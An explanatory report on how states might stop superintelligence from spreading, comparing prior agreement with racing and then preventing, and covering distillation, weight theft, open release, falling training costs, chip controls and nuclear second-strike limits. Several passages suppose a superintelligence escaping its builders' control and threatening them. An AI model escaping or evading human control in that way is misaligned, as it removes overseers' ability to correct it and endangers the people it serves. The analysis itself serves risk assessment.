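# After the first superintelligence: stopping its spread by force, by later treaty or by prior agreement

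## The two strategies and the choice between them

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first one would probably not be the last, though most public argument is about who will build it first. The factories that make advanced chips sell to many buyers, researchers in several countries know most of the same methods, and a finished AI system is a set of files that a thief could copy. Unless something stops them, other states could have their own within months or years, and smaller states and private groups may follow. A government that fears superintelligence in hostile hands or outside human control therefore has to think about later systems as well as the first.

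Governments could try to stop the spread of superintelligence in two broad ways. Under *agreement first*, they negotiate binding, verified limits before anyone builds it. Under *race then prevent*, one state builds it first and then stops the others, either by force or by a treaty that it offers from a position of strength. Both strategies need monitoring, and both ultimately depend on someone being willing to destroy a data centre, so neither is purely peaceful. They differ in when that threat comes, whom it falls on and whether those people consented to the rules beforehand.

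### Terms and competitors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, a lower bar than superintelligence. Many writers on international security prefer this term. They often expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research would help to build its own successors. The distinction still matters for strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), an analysis of a possible US-China race, focuses on artificial superintelligence (ASI) because a state might profit from AGI only gradually, by spreading it through the economy, and other states could keep pace by doing the same. The case for racing depends on a more abrupt jump that leaves the loser no time to catch up.

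In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A White House statement about "SI" may therefore be about something as ordinary as a chatbot.

The *first mover* is the first state to have superintelligence or to control a company that has it. A *follower* is any state or group that could build or obtain it afterwards. *Proliferation* is the spread of superintelligence, or of the means to build it, beyond the first mover. Those means include *compute*, which is the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the calculations done on them.

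Katzke and Futerman expect a first project to cost so much that only rich states with AI labs, data centres and chip factories under their control could carry it out. In late 2026 the main competitors are the United States and China, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the "two leading AI powers" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). There is no public evidence that either state has superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it "only a theoretical possibility" for now, but that may change soon. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that the forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer since.

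A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when that rival is not about to attack. Strategists usually keep "pre-emptive" for attacks on an enemy who is about to strike, but writers on AI often use it for both. In an AI race, a state that was losing might attack the leader's data centres before the leader built a superintelligence, or the first state to build one might later attack a follower's data centres.

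### Agreement first

This strategy begins with governments sharing a fear of superintelligence, including their own. That fear gives them a reason to stop, whereas a government that fears only its rival's superintelligence has a reason to hurry. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases most of its case on this first step. It argues that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would keep a treaty sincerely and help to enforce it.

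The parties next have to negotiate what to limit, and proposals vary widely. Some would set safety standards and controls on compute. Others would pool the work in one international project, or halt it until someone can show how to do it safely, as a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would.

The parties then have to check on each other, which is called *verification*. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about this. They argue that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspection has worked best in the past under those conditions. This is the weakest part of their case, because the companies nearest to superintelligence today also sell AI to the public, and a forbidden project could run in a data centre full of permitted ones. Rendall and colleagues observe, while discussing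 the balance of power, that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

The last step is enforcement, which also applies to states that haven't signed. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on their site that some nations might not share the alarm and might press ahead recklessly. The signatories would then have to stop them, first with sanctions or sabotage and, if nothing else worked, with air strikes. This would still be a preventive attack, but on an unfinished project and by states that had accepted the same limits themselves.

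### Race then prevent

The best-known statement of this strategy is "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to win by a wide margin, which meant securing the AI labs against Chinese spies and building the largest data centres in America. In his view, a two-year lead would be healthy, but a two-month lead would leave the winner no margin for safety.

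The reason to build superintelligence first is power. Aschenbrenner wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". A lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*.

The first mover has to keep control of the system, both while it is winning and afterward. Aschenbrenner would use part of the lead for this. The leader might pause for six months in the middle of the fastest progress to get better assurances, or divert a large share of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a racing state would be so patient, since competition pushes it to build before it has adequate controls. They also point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own builder if it escaped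 control. Even an obedient system would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, and they think American democracy would be unlikely to survive that.

The first mover's last step is to stop the followers. It could do this by force, through sabotage or preventive attacks with weapons that superintelligence had helped to design. Aschenbrenner prefers a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would decisively win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept rules against proliferation. He took the model from nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, backed by American military power. The treaty therefore depends on the threat of force, which gives followers a reason to sign.

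A *later treaty*, strictly, is one that states negotiate after one of them has superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's offer could come somewhat earlier, because he would open talks when the outcome was clear. He hoped that an early offer would prevent a desperate attempt to sabotage the Western project.

Aschenbrenner called the hope of settling the matter before the race "fanciful". He compared it with the arms reductions of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained a cheat very little. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would lack that protection, because a cheat would need only a few months' lead if a lead that short decides everything.

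The argument is serious, but it depends on how long cheating would take and how soon inspectors would notice. It also counts against racing. If a lead of a few months is decisive, the state that is behind has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that there would be a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres in that window.

### The rival AI deployment problem

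The "rival AI deployment problem", an older framing from 2022, presents the choice from the position of the state that is behind. That state has strong evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it believes that this would threaten its interests or values. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

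Acquiescence avoids a war but leaves every decision to the rival, including how much care to take over safety. The framing's author thought great powers were unlikely to accept that. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 ended in war. But the Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The second case also counts against the "race then prevent" strategy, because the first mover let its follower catch up.

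Coercion ranges from sanctions through sabotage to military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme, for example, had faced sanctions, then the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed centrifuges, and by 2022 also the threat of bombing. Such measures mostly just delay a determined state. When one fails, the coercing state has to give up or do something more dangerous.

An agreement before deployment would mainly commit the parties to deploy no superintelligence until they could show it was aligned, and to settle in advance which uses to allow. Drug discovery would be easy to accept, but fundamental physics would be harder because it might yield new weapons. To reassure each other, the parties could run a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or they could inspect one another's data centres and track where the leading experts worked.

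The author judged agreement the least bad of the three, largely by ruling out the others, since great powers would not stay passive and threats could end in catastrophe. The author also hoped that very careful threats might push a reluctant state to resume negotiating. The *commitment problem* remained unsolved. In this problem, a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honor it after becoming stronger.

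Elimination provides only modest support, because it shows that the other options are bad without showing that this one would work. The framing also depends on large assumptions, including that advanced AI arrives suddenly in a single system and that each state knows how far its rival has got. It largely stops at deployment, so it covers little of what a winner would do about followers.

### What other states would have to do

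No state can carry out either strategy alone, because each step depends on what others do. A strategy is plausible only if states in their position tend to behave as it requires.

| Strategy | Step | What other states would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement first | Shared alarm | Believe that superintelligence endangers them whoever builds it |
| | Negotiation | Give up their own chance of winning |
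| | Verification | Let foreigners inspect their chips and data centres |
| | Enforcement | Help to punish a violator, even a powerful one |
| Race then prevent | Winning | Fall behind without attacking the leader or stealing its work |
| | Keeping control | Stay far enough back that the leader can afford to slow down |
| | Stopping followers by force | Give way without retaliating, and fail to hide their projects |
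| | Later treaty | Accept lasting inferiority and trust the first mover's promises |

The assumptions about states also have to stay the same from one row to the next. Katzke and Futerman base their whole critique of racing on this point. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments know it. But a Chinese government that knew it would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might well attack before the project succeeded. Advocates of racing therefore cannot assume that China understands the advantage well enough to compete for it but not well enough to interfere.

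Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) similarly argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable one. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They note that states that feared a decisive shift in power have started preventive wars before. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless.

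Agreement first has its own problem of consistency. Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also understand what they stood to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman reply that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which every state likes mutual restraint best and races only because it expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the others did, so reassurance would not help. Which dilemma states face depends a good deal on what leaders expect to happen to the winner. A government has little to gain by cheating if it thinks it could lose control of its own superintelligence, but a great deal if it is confident of keeping control.

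## How superintelligence would spread after the first one

Both strategies have to keep followers from getting superintelligence, and how hard that is depends on how they could get it. A follower could develop its own, copy the leader's research ideas, train its own system on the answers of the leader's system, steal that system, or download one that somebody has released. All the evidence comes from today's weaker AI, and nobody knows how well it applies to superintelligence.

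A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

### Independent development

To build its own superintelligence, a state needs researchers, data, electricity and, above all, compute, where states trying to catch up are weakest. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

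Clever methods probably don't close a gap of that size. A poor lab has good reason to gamble on methods that save compute, and China's DeepSeek has found some. But testing a method also takes compute, and labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Some methods also save more in larger runs, which favours labs that can afford them. Rich labs also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore thinks the rich labs are more likely to find the next big saving in compute.

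It is hard to say how long independent development would take, because no follower today works in isolation. The lags researchers measure include a good deal of copying, so a state cut off from the leader's ideas and outputs would probably need longer. It would still have the advantage, which the first mover lacked, of knowing that superintelligence was possible.

### Leaked ideas and borrowed answers

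Research ideas leak through published papers, gossip and people who change jobs. A follower still has to train its own model, but it can skip many failed experiments. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little about it was public. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, had several imitators within months. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, may have used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

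SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead, rivals work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next jump. Secrecy can lengthen the cycle but probably can't end it. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Ideas also flow from poor labs to rich ones, so leaks help leaders as well as followers.

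Training on a leader's outputs helps followers catch up. A follower puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own on the answers. People in the industry loosely call this distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing it with its Claude models. Only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are needed to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

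A copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Followers also have to do some of the training themselves, by letting the model learn from its own trial and error.

A first mover could close this channel by letting no outsider use its superintelligence. That would complicate the bargain Aschenbrenner proposed, in which followers accept limits in return for a share of the benefits. If the benefit is access to the system, followers could train their own models on its answers. The first mover could give them finished drugs and designs instead, but they would then depend on it for each new one.

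### Stolen and released weights

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take little more than two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. The weights of a superintelligence might be much larger, but a thief would still need access to the systems that hold them rather than the industrial capacity to train a model.

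Good security could slow the theft of model weights, for example by limiting who can access them and how much data can leave the building. Insiders are harder to guard against. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists insider threats among the problems that have no neat technical fix, along with the loss of productivity when security is too tight. Outsiders can't usefully estimate the probability of a theft, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to disclose one.

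Stealing a superintelligence wouldn't make the thief equal to the first mover. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on how many chips it can run its AI on as well as on how capable the AI is, so a thief with one cluster could run only a few copies, far fewer than the first mover. But even a few copies could do AI research, and Barnett warns that running a model able to automate such research could be enough to drive rapid progress in algorithms.

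Superintelligence could also spread without theft, through open release. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then use them the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, treats such a release as irreversible. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't withdraw them. Suitable hardware is also becoming easier to find. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less.

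A government could forbid its own labs to publish model weights, and some companies already hesitate to do so for commercial reasons. But the first mover's caution doesn't restrain other developers. If a later developer builds a superintelligence and publishes the weights, every other state and group can have it, so whether superintelligence spreads this way depends on the least careful developer.

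### How far behind followers are

Researchers usually measure a model's lag by finding when a leading model first matched its score on a set of *benchmarks*, or standard tests. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It put the average lag for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

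The short figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which labs can't prepare for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

Headline benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to how far a rival has caught up in dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. British and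 American government testers then measured the model's hacking ability directly. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws, while the best models averaged 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

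For hacking, half a year is a better estimate of the lag than three months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI measured six to seven months in October.

These figures all compare publicly available models. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, and a first mover would have strong reasons to keep superintelligence private. The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Leading companies can also use more AI for their own research than their rivals can. But China can smuggle chips, rent them abroad and learn to make better ones.

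The first mover's nearest rival would probably reach superintelligence within about a year if it keeps its chips and nobody intervenes. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner calls "healthy" is much longer than any average gap measured between American and Chinese AI.

### Why falling costs matter most

The cost of training determines how many others can build a superintelligence after the nearest follower does. Cost is the hardest thing for the first developer to control. The developer can guard its weights and withhold access to its system, but it can't keep researchers elsewhere from finding cheaper methods.

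Suppose that the first superintelligence takes a $10 billion training run, and that the cost of repeating the run falls by a factor of *f* every year. The cost would fall a thousandfold, to $10 million, in log 1,000 / log *f* years. That is about 6.3 years if costs fall threefold a year, and 3 years if they fall tenfold. Thousands of organisations could then afford a run that few states or companies could have paid for at first.

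| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after two years | Years until $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $1.1 billion | 6.3 |
| Fourfold | $625 million | 5.0 |
| Tenfold | $100 million | 3.0 |
| Sixtyfold | $2.8 million | 1.7 |

The usual estimate, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, is that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a 1.3-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware to the threefold estimate, which makes roughly fourfold in all.

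Other estimates are higher because they count more kinds of improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, add a further threefold gain a year. Combined with the gain in training, that makes ninefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of equal ability from different years and finds a median of about tenfold, but the individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

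The annual rate was still uncertain in late 2026. Barnett puts it at three- to sixtyfold, and Tadepalli (2026) finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Threefold is a cautious assumption, and tenfold is plausible.

Epoch AI's figure of about 13-fold a year, published in September 2026, measures how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model is falling. It does not belong in this range, which covers the cost of training a model. The rate of decline also varies a great deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found yearly falls from about threefold to a thousandfold. These declines matter most to people who steal or download a model, because they have to run it but not train it.

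The example may make spread look too easy. The price of the final run leaves out the experiments before it, which often cost more. Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of better algorithms might have cut the computing needed for very small runs only about twentyfold, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. But those runs amounted to less than a minute's work for one modern AI chip, so they are weak evidence about a $10 million project.

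Governments could also slow the fall by restricting the research behind it, though a method is almost impossible to take back once published. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months, because a limit on compute becomes less effective as each chip achieves more.

Superintelligence could speed up the fall in costs, starting with the first mover's own. Tadepalli models a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which AI research accelerates itself with no additional chips or researchers. For this to happen, the share of research tasks that AI can do has to rise quickly, since the tasks left to humans would otherwise slow down the rest. AI also has to get quickly better at turning compute into research, since a fixed stock of chips would otherwise be spread over more and more tasks.

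For each of these, the model includes a return on research, which is above 1 if doubling all past research effort more than doubles the result. Progress speeds itself up when the return is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That figure may be too high, because the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. The yearly gain in efficiency accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

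Fast efficiency gains could therefore help both the first mover and its followers. The first mover might pull far ahead in a few months, while the level it had passed became cheap for everyone else to reach. That could satisfy a state that only wanted to stay ahead, but not one that wanted nobody else to have superintelligence.

### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because states that secured uranium could set rules for everyone else. Chips are currently a tight bottleneck because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a few suppliers provide the special memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Uranium enrichment is less exclusive than chipmaking, as even Pakistan and North Korea have mastered it.

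China shows how much the bottleneck can hurt a rich and determined state. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia running on chips from China's Huawei has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But the amount of nuclear material in a bomb doesn't shrink by two thirds every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and better engineering can reduce those amounts only so far. Chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade material does. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Any regime has to let most of that trade continue, and registering and inspecting the chips is a large task.

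The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down once a superintelligence exists because, unlike a bomb, it can be copied as a file. Before then, governments mainly have to watch the few sites large enough for training. Afterwards, they may have to control every cluster that could run a stolen or published copy. Barnett also expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Control over chips is therefore strongest before the first superintelligence and weakens each year as more chips are made and training gets cheaper, which favours prior agreement. Whoever builds the first superintelligence could still cut off new supplies, but would have to deal with the chips others already hold.

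### Whether spread has to be stopped at all

People who think the world couldn't live with many superintelligences usually point to weapons. Superintelligence might make it possible to design weapons that are cheap to build and almost impossible to defend against, such as new pathogens. Deterrence can restrain a few governments that have a lot to lose, but it works badly on terrorists and doesn't prevent accidents. As training superintelligence gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build such weapons, and the policing needed to stop them will become more intrusive and less effective. On this view, limits have to come while only a few states can build superintelligence, because later limits won't work.

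The risk of losing control adds to the case for stopping the spread, because it grows with the number of developers. If, for illustration, each developer had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with two developers and about 40% with ten. This calculation assumes that the systems still under control couldn't contain one that escaped, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they could.

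Optimists about defence argue that defenders usually get the best systems first and can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers catch up. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for such preparation. Cheap AI can also help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach, and its head says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

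Some recent evidence supports the critic. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defence should also be easiest in software, since one repair can protect millions of machines. A vaccine takes much longer to make and deliver, so a head start of several months is worth less against a pathogen.

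In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the American research institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy built on resilience. They borrow the idea from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could ride out a surprise attack and still retaliate made such an attack less tempting. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The country would keep its options open however AI developed, rather than trying to win the AI race or restrict progress.

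If "AGI Rideout" is right that being second isn't fatal, a state has less reason to race or to attack the leader. The idea is most convincing for large states whose rivals improve over years, giving them time to respond. It is less convincing against a superintelligence that can devise attacks nobody has prepared for. It also offers little protection from a small group with a pathogen and doesn't stop anyone from building a system they can't control.

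Governments will probably have to decide whether to limit the spread of superintelligence before they know how good defence can be. That favours early limits, because governments can relax a limit that proves unnecessary but can't recall weights that are already public. The argument is much weaker if the limits leave one state with a monopoly on superintelligence, since that could be just as hard to undo.

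## What power a first mover would have over other states

Under a "race then prevent" strategy, building superintelligence first achieves little unless the winner can make other states stop trying to build it. A government that thinks superintelligence decides everything will see an order to give it up as a threat to its survival and will resist.

Discussions of a first mover's power usually ask whether it would have a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, defined it as advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a lead is that large depends on everyone else's capabilities. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening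 to destroy it.

A first mover that only wants to prevent proliferation needs less power than one that wants to dominate other states, because it doesn't have to govern anyone. But it has to make every follower comply with this one demand for as long as any of them could build a superintelligence.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each cleverer than the best human, and could set many of them to designing weapons. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. For comparison, armies took most of the twentieth century to get from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles and stealth aircraft. Robots would also take over factory work, and the state's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, so the state could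 build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage a technological lead can give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but it had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and much better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years of military technology, and thinks that being one to three years ahead in superintelligence could produce a gap as wide.

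Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the main protection China and Russia have. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would break deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip in and sabotage them, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He adds that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. The leading state could shut down enemy forces by hacking them, or threaten every opposing official with small drones.

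Katzke and Futerman largely agree that for a first mover to gain a decisive advantage, superintelligence would have to make military power jump abruptly and undermine a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly agreed that very fast progress would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

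### Secure second strike and Fearon's reply

A state has a *secure second strike* if its nuclear forces could absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat such forces. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired back.

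The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would make any of these reliable, and gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" for everything from present systems to superintelligence, so his argument is meant to apply to Aschenbrenner's case.

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before they existed, the stronger side could expect to win a war between great powers. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. This is a problem for a first mover, because the follower may think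 its survival depends on what is in dispute.

To change this, superintelligence would have to give its owner a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, airborne bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in this, each of which depends on sensors, missiles, software or people working as intended.

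Small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. It will destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time. If the chance for each is 99.9%, it will succeed about 90% of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance that a launcher survives to retaliate. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

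The attacker also can't reliably tell whether its chance of success is 99% or 90%, because it can't rehearse against the real target. A superintelligence could run better simulations than people can, but it would have to base them on incomplete knowledge of secret forces.

Defenders can make the problem harder, often cheaply:

- **Decoys.** A state can build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data needed to see through such tricks may be beyond any computer.
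- **Randomisation.** A general who picks a plan by tossing coins in private gives an enemy nothing to predict until the order goes out. The same trick works for missiles that change course unpredictably.
- **Air gaps.** Engineers can cut nuclear control systems off from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful attack on communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens on concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.
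- **Other delivery routes.** A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, hide them on the seabed or send them by torpedo. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon thinks worries about American missile defence contributed to that decision.

Because of those other routes, even a perfect missile shield wouldn't make its owner safe, and a perfect shield is a long way off. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that expects AI to defeat many nuclear deterrents eventually, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The interceptors have to cover the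 whole planet, so few of them are near any one launch.

North Korea is Fearon's main example of how little economic superiority helps against a nuclear state. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output. Before nuclear weapons, a country in its position would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Yet the United States can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. A first mover would be making much the same demand about AI. Fearon acknowledges that North Korea could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons aren't its only deterrent. The example is still strong evidence that a richer and better-armed state can't simply tell a nuclear one what to do.

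Fearon expects advanced AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right about this and about the limits of a first mover's power, there is good reason to stop superintelligence from spreading, but the first mover won't be able to stop it alone.

### Can anyone judge the limits of superintelligence?

Pimpale (2026) makes the most specific challenge to Fearon's view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI does most of the design and engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the leader could afford to build more of them than its rival has missiles. It could also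 launch large numbers of radar satellites to detect the wakes of submarines, then use underwater drones to follow the submarines.

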